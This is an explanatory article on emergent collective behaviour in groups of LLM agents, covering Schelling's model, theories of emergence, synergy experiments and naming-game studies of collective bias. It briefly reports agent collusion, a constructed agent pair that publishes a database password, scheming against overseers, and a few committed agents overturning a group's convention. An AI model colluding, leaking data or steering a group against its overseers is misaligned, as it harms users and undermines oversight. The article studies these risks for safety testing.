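# Emergent collective behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

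## Agents, groups and outcomes that belong to the group

Emergent collective behaviour is behaviour of a group that arises from the way its members interact and that no member shows alone. Traffic jams and bank runs are examples among people. Researchers have reported comparable effects in software where many artificial-intelligence (AI) agents exchange messages, trade or share a task. A group of agents may develop a bias that its members did not start with, agree on something harmful, keep prices above the competitive level, or produce a narrower range of ideas than the same agents would separately. Each of these is a collective outcome, meaning a fact about the whole group. Such outcomes are a concern for AI safety because most safety tests examine a single model, which has no consensus, price level or spread of ideas to measure.

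### What an LLM agent is

An agent is a system that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out. Most current AI agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to continue text. On its own, the network only turns one piece of text into another. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary computer code wrapped around it.

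For an agent that reorders stock for a shop, the harness starts by assembling a prompt, the text that goes into the model. The prompt contains standing instructions (keep twenty of each item, spend no more than a fixed sum), notes saved from earlier days, and today's stock list. The model might continue this text with a request for a supplier's price. The harness recognises the request, runs the look-up, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an order. The look-up is a tool, the agent's means of acting on the world outside the text. The saved notes are its memory. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so the agent remembers only the text that the harness stores and puts back into the prompt.

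A message from another agent reaches the model as text in the prompt, like everything else, so it can change what the agent does next. The model's output is usually sampled at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. A full description of an agent therefore gives the probability of each action it might take, given what it sees and remembers. This set of probabilities is the agent's response rule.

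### From several agents to a system

A group of agents is a multi-agent system when the actions or messages of some affect the others. A thousand copies of a customer-service agent, each talking to its own customer, don't meet this definition unless they affect one another, for instance through a file of advice that they all write to. The interaction network is the pattern of who can observe, message or otherwise affect whom. In a chain, each agent sees only its predecessor's work, while in a committee every agent reads what all the others write. Agents in a market can affect one another through the price without exchanging any messages.

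The network can change the result even when the agents stay the same. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports experiments in which agents acted one after another and the experimenters changed only the order. When the agents ran on a small Llama model, the approval rate varied by 59 percentage points across orders. The paper also reports effects in larger models, but the size of the effect in the small model does not predict its size in others.

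Moltbook is a discussion site used by a very large number of AI agents. It went online at the end of January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and thematic communities, but software does the posting. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, explains that an agent joins when a person tells it to read a file of instructions. The site's documentation then recommends that the agent return every 30 minutes to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote. A post by one agent can therefore end up in the prompt of almost any other, so the network of possible interactions is enormous.

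Much less of the network is in use than the number of registered agents suggests. On 1 October 2026 the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which only 214,000 had a verified link to a human owner. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the site's much-publicised first phase.

Researchers disagree about how social this behaviour is. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, activity and popularity were very unevenly spread and attention to a post faded with time, but upvotes rose less than in proportion to the size of a discussion, which is not the human pattern. By contrast, The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports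 on a study whose researchers concluded that the agents do not learn from one another and found no measurable effect of upvotes or comments on them.

Both findings could be right. Owners who run their agents at very different rates would produce a lopsided distribution of posts even if no agent influenced another. Owners can also set goals and topics, as Exame points out. Moltbook meets the definition of a multi-agent system because its agents read and answer one another, but it remains unsettled how much of its activity comes from that interaction.

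### Alignment, instructions and the testing of single models

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people intend and value. Developers pursue it mostly in training, by reinforcing some kinds of answers and discouraging others. For example, they train a model to decline to help with a crime, no matter who asks.

Instructions are narrower, being the text in the prompt that tells an agent what to do and what not to do in a particular job. An instruction-following failure occurs when an agent does what its instructions forbid or omits what they require. This differs from misalignment, because an agent can also faithfully carry out a harmful instruction.

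A tester can check either property with one model and a list of prompts, and usually does. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, observes that safety benchmarks for agents often score isolated tasks and so treat the system as a single point of failure. Radpour focuses on people and AI systems catching each other's mistakes, but the observation applies equally to agents interacting with other agents.

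Developers usually test models individually because they don't know what systems customers will build from them, and because a test of one model is easy to repeat and produces a score. Testing a group is harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends that testers assemble all the agents in their intended configuration, inside a closed test environment, and let them interact over many rounds. Group failures often take time to develop, and a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. Even a group test may not produce a single number. If approval rates depend on the order in which agents act, as in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, testing a single order measures only one point in a distribution.

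*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) surveyed work on AI safety and AI ethics for themes that connect the two fields. The rarest theme was the safety of many AI systems taken together, with six papers. The count excludes work that stays within one field, so it shows that the fields rarely connect on this topic but is weak evidence of how much research exists on it overall.

Testing models one at a time cannot guarantee that they will be safe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls an agent "safe in isolation" if a system consisting of that agent alone is safe on every input, and then constructs pairs of agents that are each safe in isolation but unsafe together. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that one agent sends its partner the password to a database, and the other posts on a public page whatever its partner sends. Alone, the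 first agent's message reaches nobody and the second has nothing to post, but together they publish the password.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. On this view, a need for separate "collective alignment" would show that it had not held.

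A constructed pair proves that the failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure occurs or that tests of single agents are useless for forecasting what a group will do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review that cites a 2025 list of seven multi-agent risk factors by Hammond and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that collusion, cascading failures and leaks of information between agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". Whether these outcomes can be predicted this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of groups.

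### Schelling's segregation model

The gap between members and group is easiest to see when the members are so simple that nothing about them is hidden. The economist Schelling described such a case in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and then in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He asked what residential pattern results when people care about their neighbours' colour and move accordingly. He represented people as stars and zeros in a row on paper. Each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours (four on either side) to be of their own kind. Anyone who was discontented moved to the nearest point that met this demand, without anticipating what others would do.

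A smaller version uses twelve counters, six marked X and six marked O, arranged in a ring so that none is at an end. A counter stays in place if at least two of its four nearest neighbours, two on each side, match it. Suppose first that X and O alternate. Every counter then has exactly two matches, so none moves and the ring stays fully mixed.

Swapping the fifth and sixth counters leaves the four counters in places 3, 5, 6 and 8 with one match each. The discontented counters take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest gap where it would be content, or to the one on the right if two are equally near. A counter that has become content by its turn stays put, and one that becomes discontented during the round waits for the next round.

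| Step | The ring (place 12 adjoins place 1) | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X O X O O X X O X O X O | |
| Move 1 | X O O O X X X O X O X O | The X in place 3 goes right, past two Os. The counters from places 5 and 6 are now content and stay. |
| Move 2 | X O O O X X X X O O X O | The O in place 8 goes right, past an X and an O. |
| Move 3 | O O O X X X X X O O X O | The X in place 1, content at the start, lost a match when the first X left. It goes right, past three Os. |
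| Move 4 | O O O X X X X X O O X O | The O in place 9 goes past the O beside it, so the pattern looks the same. |
| Move 5 | O O O X X X X X X O O O | The X in place 11 has only Os around it and goes left, past two of them. |

Every counter is content again, and the ring now consists of one block of Xs and one of Os. In the alternating ring, half of each counter's neighbours matched it. The average is now three-quarters, although no counter needs more than half to be content. Four of the twelve counters have no neighbour of the other kind.

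Schelling's longer row behaved similarly. Of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order, 26 were discontented at the start. After two rounds all were content. They had formed six clusters averaging about twelve members, and 81.5% of neighbours matched. Thirty of the seventy had no neighbour of the opposite kind. He also scattered counters over a board of 13 by 16 squares, where a counter's neighbours were those on the eight squares around it. The order of moves greatly affected which pattern emerged but had little effect on its general character.

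Segregation in the model depends on the share of matching neighbours the rule requires for each counter, and it climbs steeply as that share rises from roughly 35% to 50%. When the required share was about a third, segregation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 matching neighbours for each opposite one. At one-half or more, the ratio rose above four to one. These results don't support the claim, often made when people retell the model, that even the faintest preference for one's own kind divides a city.

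Schelling's model shows that a divided pattern can arise in a group whose members would all have been content with a mixed one, so an observer who sees only the pattern cannot infer that anyone wanted it. The model does not explain the segregation of actual cities. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and income differences, and granted that both might matter more than the individual choices he modelled. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation came about in America.

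### Two levels of description

The ring can be described by the rule each counter follows, which is to move if fewer than two of its four neighbours match it. It can also be described by its overall state, such as the number of blocks, their length and the average share of matching neighbours. The concept of a block is not part of the rule and does not apply to a single counter. Someone who examined one counter would see that it accepts a half-and-half neighbourhood, and might wrongly conclude that a ring of such counters will stay mixed. Deriving the blocks from the rule requires working through the moves.

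With LLM agents, the lower level is each agent's response rule, and the upper level is the group's consensus, price or range of ideas. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) divides the upper level into local interactions between agents, the configuration of groups and networks, and the dynamics of whole populations. It separates all three from problems with a single agent, such as scheming (covertly working against its overseers). Getting from the lower level to the upper is harder here than on Schelling's ring, because Schelling stated his rule in a sentence, while a researcher can only estimate an LLM agent's rule by sampling its answers. Changing the prompt may also change the rule.

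Keeping the levels apart raises three questions about groups of AI agents:

- What makes a collective outcome emergent? The blocks on the ring clearly came from the interaction, but a group that gives biased answers may just consist of agents that were biased beforehand. Emergence also comes in degrees, and a useful definition needs a test that can fail.
- Do agents that converge on one strategy cost their group its cognitive diversity, meaning the differences in how its members represent and solve problems? Schelling's counters all followed one rule from the start, so his model cannot settle this.
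- How do collective failures differ from disobedience by one agent? Every counter on the ring obeyed its rule at every move, and an investigator looking for the one that caused the division would not find it. Groups of LLM agents may fail in this way too, or they may fail because one member broke its instructions and the others followed, and the remedies for the two would be different.

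## What "emergent" means and how to test for it

People who call a group's behaviour emergent may mean any of four things: the group has a property that its members lack, the outcome surprised observers, nobody can find the outcome without simulating the group step by step, or nobody could derive it from the members even in principle. These claims differ greatly in strength, and good evidence for one can be worthless for another.

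### Four claims behind one word

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all matter, but denied that a scientist who knows those laws can work upwards from them to chemistry, biology or society. He wrote that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. One of his examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it thirty years before anyone did.

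Anderson also described how a large system can become less symmetrical than the rules it follows. The ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip, and the laws of physics favour neither the upright pyramid nor the inverted one. The nitrogen slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule spends equal time in each orientation. Heavier molecules of the same shape invert more slowly, or so rarely that nobody has seen it happen. A large crystal can keep one orientation for longer than the age of the universe, even though the laws still favour neither. A group of agents looks similar when it is stuck with one of two words that it could equally well have adopted. Anderson, however, doubted that there was a useful parallel between simple physics and culture.

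A system can easily have properties that its parts lack. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, calls a property nominally emergent if a whole can have it but its parts cannot. Being a circle is an example, because a single point has no shape. But we can directly deduce that a figure is a circle if we know that all its points are the same distance from a centre. Bedau calls such properties "resultant". Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, remarks that file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties if the only requirement is that their parts lack them.

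Surprise is a poor criterion for a different reason. The same outcome could count as emergent for a newcomer but not for a colleague who had seen it before. Chalmers defines weak emergence as a high-level phenomenon that is unexpected given the low-level principles, and in an older note printed with the same paper he accepts that this makes emergence partly psychological. Bedau defines "weak emergence" differently, without reference to surprise.

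Strong emergence is at the other extreme. Chalmers defines it as the case where truths about the whole do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear example. Bedau regards the idea as logically possible but of no use to science, and points out that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, which were by then about twenty-five years old.

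Bedau's own definition, first given in *Weak Emergence* (1997), falls between these extremes. It applies to a system made of parts, with a rule D for how the parts change from one moment to the next. A fact P about the whole system is weakly emergent if it follows from D, the system's starting state and any outside influences, but can be derived only by simulation. Simulation here means applying D repeatedly to reach the result, because no formula gives it directly.

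His main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician Conway devised. It consists of a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a live cell survives only if two or three were. Four live cells in a square never change, as anyone can check in a minute. A certain pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, churns irregularly and throws off debris, and the only known way to learn whether it grows for ever is to run it. (It stops growing after 1,103 steps.)

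Bedau insists that the need to simulate is a fact about the system, not a result of human ignorance. Even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate, though it would do so faster than people. Some philosophers disagree. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* cites Wilson's objection that a definition based on deducibility can only describe our knowledge, and tries to answer it with a metaphysical reading. The dispute changes little for software testers, who have to run the system on either view.

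Bedau counts each chance event as an outside condition, so even a random system's course follows from its rule once those events are fixed. LLM agents' outputs are randomly sampled, so one run of a group shows only one of many possible courses. A claim about what such groups tend to do therefore needs many runs.

### The sense that safety claims need

A safety researcher who calls an outcome emergent usually means that testing one agent at a time would have missed it. This claim doesn't require strong emergence, because a price cartel among trading programs can fit it even if the cartel is derivable in principle. Nominal emergence is too weak, since it only requires a property that no single agent has. A consensus meets that requirement even when every agent arrived with the same opinion, which tests of single agents could have revealed.

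Weak emergence fits if its definition is loosened slightly. On Bedau's strict wording, an outcome stops being weakly emergent once someone finds a formula for it, even though a tester who looks at only one agent will still miss it. The looser definition requires only that any derivation of the outcome, long or short, take into account how the agents affect one another. Bedau also allowed for degrees of weak emergence, and mentions outcomes that could be derived without simulation but only in more steps than any human could grasp. How far the outcomes of groups of language models can be derived without simulation is an empirical question.

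He also explains why testing in isolation can fail. When a part's behaviour depends on its neighbours, a tester cannot tell from how it acts alone, or in a few simple settings, how it will act in more complicated ones. A tester could show a single agent the messages it will receive from the others, but would generally have to run the others to find out what those messages will be.

A researcher can use two checks to test whether an outcome is emergent. The first is to give the same agents the same task with no way to affect one another. If the outcome is emergent, it should disappear or change. The second is to check whether any single agent's own plan or instructions already contain the outcome, which none should if it is emergent.

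A group's average height fails the first comparison because it is calculated from the members' individual heights and would be the same if they never met. This is true even when no member is of average height, as with two people of 1.50 and 1.90 metres, whose average is 1.70.

Suppose instead that a hundred agents running on one model receive the same question and all give the same wrong answer. If each agent gets that question wrong 99 times in 100, then on average 99 will be wrong, and all hundred will be wrong in about 37% of trials, even if they never communicate. This could be extremely damaging, and it may shock someone who expected a hundred opinions to be safer than one, but it isn't emergent, because asking one agent a few times exposes the fault. Changing the model or using several different models could fix it, but changing which agents talk to each other would not remove the cause.

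A traffic jam counts as emergent. Each driver brakes when the car ahead gets too close. On a crowded road, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars some way back come to a halt. The jam then travels backwards along the road while every driver in it is trying to go forwards. A driver alone on an empty road would show none of this. Engineers have equations for the density at which jams become likely, so some facts about jams don't meet Bedau's strict wording. But those equations describe how cars affect one another, so a tester with only one car couldn't use them.

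The plan that one agent hands to the rest is harder to classify. It passes the first comparison, because the coordinated behaviour vanishes without the messages. It fails the second, because the whole outcome is already in the planner's output and the other agents only carry it out. The verdict would change if the other agents altered the plan as they passed it on, until the group did something that none of them had proposed. It would also change in part if the group could have followed any of several planners and its interactions settled on this one. In that case the leadership would be emergent, though the plan would still come from one agent.

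### Synergy

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses information theory to test for emergence. The basic quantity is mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin.

Synergy is information that two variables give jointly and neither gives alone. For example, the parity of two fair coin flips, A and B, is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. Someone who sees only A still has even odds on the parity, because B is as likely to match as not. The mutual information I(A; parity) is therefore 0, and so is I(B; parity). Someone who sees both coins knows the parity for certain, so I(A and B together; parity) = 1 bit, all of it synergy.

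The opposite is redundancy. If B is a copy of A and the task is to predict A's face, each coin gives the full bit and the second adds nothing. A source may also give information that the other lacks, which is unique information. Partial information decomposition, the method Riedl used, splits what two sources reveal about a target T into these parts:

I(A and B together; T) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

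For the parity the sum is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1, and for the copied coin it is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 0.

Synergy is different from weak emergence. Chalmers cites the parity function (XOR) as something whose properties follow obviously from its parts, and working out the parity of two coins takes one step. A positive synergy score is evidence that a group's members are informative together in a way they are not separately. It does not show whether the outcome was hard to derive, or whether it was good or bad.

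### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl's agents played a game that Goldstone and colleagues had designed for groups of people. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents exchange no messages and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

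Suppose there are ten agents, the target is 187, and each agent follows the standard strategy of guessing the midpoint of the range still open. They all say 25, which totals 250, too high. They then all say 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too low), 21 (210, too high) and 19 (190, too high). Each agent now has evidence that 18 is too low and 19 is too high, and there is no whole number between them. The group can win only if its members stop behaving alike, for example if seven say 19 and three say 18.

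An agent playing alone would find any target in its range by this method within a few rounds, but ten copies of the same agent get stuck. This failure can be derived in a few steps, but only by considering all ten agents together. That makes it emergent in the sense a safety tester needs, even without a measurement of synergy. Riedl instead looked for signs that LLM agents develop the complementary behaviour that gets a group unstuck.

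The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions, using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the plain condition, the prompt recommended the midpoint strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think through what the others might guess and adapt to complement the group. Riedl calls this a theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think.

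Riedl recorded each agent's guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, and the group's error as the sum of the guesses minus the target. Riedl then reduced both to "high" or "low" and applied three measures.

- Emergence capacity takes two agents and asks how much their present guesses reveal about the next guesses of both. It keeps only the synergy part, and a group's score is the median over all its pairs.
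- The practical criterion is I(error now; error next round) minus the sum, over all the agents, of I(that agent's guess now; error next round). It is positive when the group's error is a better guide to its own future than the members' separate contributions added together. If ten agents all carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a group with real synergy can still score below zero.
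- The coalition test measures how much three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, and how much of that the best-informed pair among them would miss.

Games are short, and estimates of information from few observations tend to be too high. A positive score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores from data that lack the structure being tested. Riedl produced such data by shuffling the game records in two ways. One shuffle randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents, which preserves each round's total but destroys any consistent roles. The other cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and reorders them, which removes longer-run coordination. The corrected score is the real score minus the median shuffled score. As a further baseline, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically follow the midpoint strategy.

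The p-values in the table are the probability of a result at least this strong if chance alone were at work.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion: p-value for corrected scores above zero | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Information that three agents give about the next error: p-value for corrected scores above zero | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

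On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 0.05 threshold, while chance alone would produce about 5%. The evidence comes from pooling the groups. Many showed a slight effect in the same direction, and the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ in every condition, but more than a quarter had corrected scores below zero. The criterion can support a claim about hundreds of groups, but an engineer assessing a single group would learn very little from it.

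Emergence capacity did better on single groups, with 32% significant overall. The figure was lowest for the theory-of-mind groups, whose agents had been thinking about one another, and their corrected score was only marginally above zero (p = 0.099). The ranking of the conditions also depends on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the data into three levels instead of two and removed straight-line trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed and the theory-of-mind groups clearly failed. Against the mechanical midpoint players, only the theory-of-mind groups passed. Riedl considers the second baseline stricter and more relevant, which is reasonable, but the conclusion is not yet secure because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

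The coalition test gave the clearest difference between the prompts. Sets of three agents carried significant information about where the group was heading only in the theory-of-mind condition, and even there they added practically nothing to the best pair. Riedl interprets this as a sign that the agents were all responding to the same public feedback, which made the group more predictable without any intricate division of labour. Agents in this condition also showed the most consistent differences in how high they guessed or how quickly they adjusted. Their prompt had asked them to complement the group, so some of these differences come from following instructions.

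The groups' success rates at the game did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a group needs both a common aim and different contributions. The theory-of-mind prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, plain groups won 11% of games and mostly swung between too high and too low. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, they won 60%. Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, won 51%, but only after Riedl added a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering more than once. Without that line, they kept puzzling over how 8 could be too low and 9 too high.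 For Gemini and the small Llama, the pooled p-values on the practical criterion showed no emergence, although some of the corrected scores did show it.

Riedl warns that synergy is hard to estimate and that one game is limited evidence, so my reading of these numbers should not be taken as exposing a hidden weakness.

### A shared canvas

Agents that can all see one another's work do not necessarily produce anything collective. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) reports a case where the experimenter hoped for emergence and did not get it. The experiment used the Poietic Generator, a drawing game that Auber has run with people since 1986. Each participant controls one small square (20 by 20 pixels in the current version) of a shared canvas and sees the whole canvas change in real time. The game has no theme, score or end point. Human sessions often begin in noise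 and then develop shared forms. In one, a kindergarten child drew a little house, and within minutes the other children had filled the canvas with copies.

Auber gave the squares to 25 LLM agents and asked them to observe what was happening and do something together. Each agent produced an elaborate, internally consistent drawing and a sophisticated justification for it. The whole canvas was an incoherent collage, much as one would expect if the agents had drawn separately.

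Auber argues that people cannot take in an arbitrarily complicated picture, so they drift towards forms simple enough to notice and copy. A language model doesn't need to simplify because it can describe almost anything at length. He adds that the wordiness benefited the companies that sell the computation. The experiment cannot separate that idea from the simpler explanation that the prompt set no limit on length.

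He next imposed a word budget. Agents that could describe the emerging collective forms within the budget were free to act on their descriptions, while the others had to copy a neighbour's pixels. In a session with nine agents, boundaries between squares began to dissolve and simple shared forms spread. This is weaker evidence of emergence than it sounds, because the instruction to copy already builds in convergence, much as a planner's message specifies the plan. The group was also smaller than before. The instruction did not determine which forms would spread, so their selection could be emergent.

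In the third phase Auber dropped the budget and added an observer agent, which scored the canvas for unexpectedness, U = C_w − C_d. C_w is the complexity of producing the picture and C_d is the complexity of describing it. A face scores high because it takes many particular pixels to make and one word to describe. The drawing agents received the score, tried to raise it, and began to complete one another's half-recognisable shapes. At one point several contributions together formed a cat drinking milk. No agent had been told to draw that scene, so it is a better candidate for emergence than the copying was. But the observer ran on the same underlying model as the drawing agents, which may have made their typical drawings easier for it to recognise.

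The fourth phase kept the score and added a public ranking of agents by how well they predicted the effect of their actions on that score. Agents could follow the best predictors. Some became leaders whom others imitated, then lost that position when a new motif became established elsewhere on the canvas. Auber regards this shifting hierarchy as a product of the agents' interaction, since they all started on equal terms.

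If agents can see a public ranking and follow one another, leaders are likely to appear. Auber acknowledges this but replies that some agents were already being imitated more than others in the word-budget phase, before any ranking existed. Their positions could explain that. If nine agents occupy a three-by-three block and each copies a random neighbour, diagonals included, the one in the middle will be copied about four times as often as one in a corner. Auber did not control for position, the order of agents in the prompt or the prompt's wording, and the sessions lasted about an hour. He proposes running the game again with the scores hidden, which would show whether leaders still appear when agents can't see who is ahead.

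## Shared conventions that the agents did not individually prefer

The effect of interaction is easier to isolate in the naming game than in a shared drawing, which can turn out in many more ways. In the naming game, the group either settles on one word or doesn't. Researchers can replay the game thousands of times and compare the group's choice with what its members preferred beforehand. Groups of LLM agents have repeatedly settled on words that their members did not favour, and sometimes on words they disfavoured.

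### The naming game

The game models how conventions form. A convention is a practice, such as driving on the left, that everyone in a group follows and expects others to follow, although another practice would have worked just as well.

In the two-word version, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random. Each names one of the words without knowing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then sees what its partner said, and it remembers only its last few meetings, usually five. No agent sees how popular each word is in the group or gets a reward for group-wide agreement.

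Four agents, A to D, are enough to show how an early accident becomes a convention. Suppose each agent says either Q or M, choosing the word that occurs more often in its memory of its own and its partners' words. If the two words are tied, it repeats what its latest partner said. If its memory is empty, it picks at random.

| Round | Agents | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Q, M | No match |
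| 1 | C and D | M, M | Match |
| 2 | A and C | M, M | Match |
| 2 | B and D | Q, M | No match |
| 3 | A and D | M, M | Match |
| 3 | B and C | M, M | Match |

After round 1, A and B each remember one Q and one M, so each adopts the other's word. A then meets C, who also says M. B meets D, who says M, which leaves B with two of each word and M as the latest one heard. From round 3 on, all four say M, and every further match adds Ms to their memories.

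If C and D had both happened to say Q in round 1, the same pairings and rule would have led everyone to say Q by round 3. The rule treats the two words alike, so Q and M should become the convention equally often over many games. A group has a collective bias if it departs from this even split by more than its members' initial preferences explain.

### Conventions among 24 language models

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 LLM agents play the game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers gave each agent a description of a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and a list of Player 1's last five meetings, and asked what Player 1 should choose next. The prompt did not mention a wider group.

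In the first experiment, the agents chose among ten letters. Every model reached a consensus, and all except Llama 2, the oldest, did so by about round 15. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached a consensus, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters before every choice. This matters because language models can favour an option for its position in a list. In a similar game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents running on five models matched in all of their first twenty meetings, always by choosing the first of ten names. That kind of consensus is not emergent. The same is true of the consensus in Llama 3 groups that could choose from the whole alphabet, because they settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred.

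Ashery and colleagues narrowed the choice to the letters Q and M to separate the group's preference from its members'. Agents with empty memories showed no statistically detectable preference for either letter on any of the four models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the preprint of the same paper, reports that M won all 40 games with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Individual Llama 3 agents had picked M in 2,435 of 5,000 first choices, slightly less than half.

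The Llama results are too lopsided to be chance. The Claude result is weaker, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also varies with the pair of letters. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y in all 40 games but F over J in only 24, a split well within the range of chance.

### How neutral agents produce a biased group

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a word that had just produced a match and switched to its partner's word after a mismatch. Its second choice, averaged over the four possible outcomes of a first meeting, was still neutral, but its third choice was biased.

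Each row of the table gives their third-choice figures for one kind of history. The first column of figures gives the chance that the agent says M when the history points to M, and the second gives the chance that it says Q when the letters are swapped throughout. An agent with no bias towards either letter would have equal figures in each row.

| First two meetings | Says M | Says Q in the mirror image |
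|---|---|---|
| Two matches on the same word | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| A mismatch, then a match on the partner's word | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| A match, then a mismatch (switches to the partner's word) | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Two mismatches (switches to the latest partner's word) | 0.848 | 0.451 |

The figure for M is higher in every row, and the gap is widest where the agent's experience was most mixed. Across all eight histories, the average chance of saying M is 0.563. Because of this small lead, other agents hear M more often, which fills their memories with M and increases the lead.

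Each agent's response rule contains the hidden bias, but an agent with an empty memory never shows it. The preprint also reports a test of a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, using two random strings in place of letters. A bias appeared by the second choice, so instruction training cannot be the only cause.

### Committed minorities

A few agents that refuse to follow a group's established convention may be able to change it. Ashery and colleagues started groups in complete agreement on one letter, then added committed agents, which always said the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the rest, and their share of the group.

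| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any outside pressure. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that put the threshold at about 25%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* describes a group of 24 in which six committed agents, also 25%, overturned an established name within 162 meetings.

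The 2% figure, which suggests that one hostile agent could redirect nearly fifty others, is less alarming than it sounds. It applies to Llama 3 groups that the experimenters had placed on Q, and no Llama 3 group settled there in 40 free games. Overturning the convention that these groups do reach took six agents. The percentages are also not strictly comparable between models. Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and only three runs. The other groups had to convert within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have converted them with more time.

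### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute that these conventions are spontaneous. The models' training data probably includes published research on coordination games, so the agents may be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules. Most identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating the same move as the best choice after a match, and many predicted that the players would converge.

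Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they questioned answered that it was playing against one opponent. Keeping the first successful word is sensible in a game with a single partner. In a group, however, different pairs settle on different words, and agents that never switched would prevent a general consensus. An agent that was only reproducing a known outcome would not abandon an established convention under pressure from a minority either.

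Barrie and Törnberg's objection is strongest against the claim that LLM groups organise themselves as people do. It does little to explain the collective bias, because an agent that knows players converge still has no reason to converge on M in particular. The effect of a response rule once many agents follow it also matters more to a safety tester than the rule's origin.

### Eleven word pairs and four models

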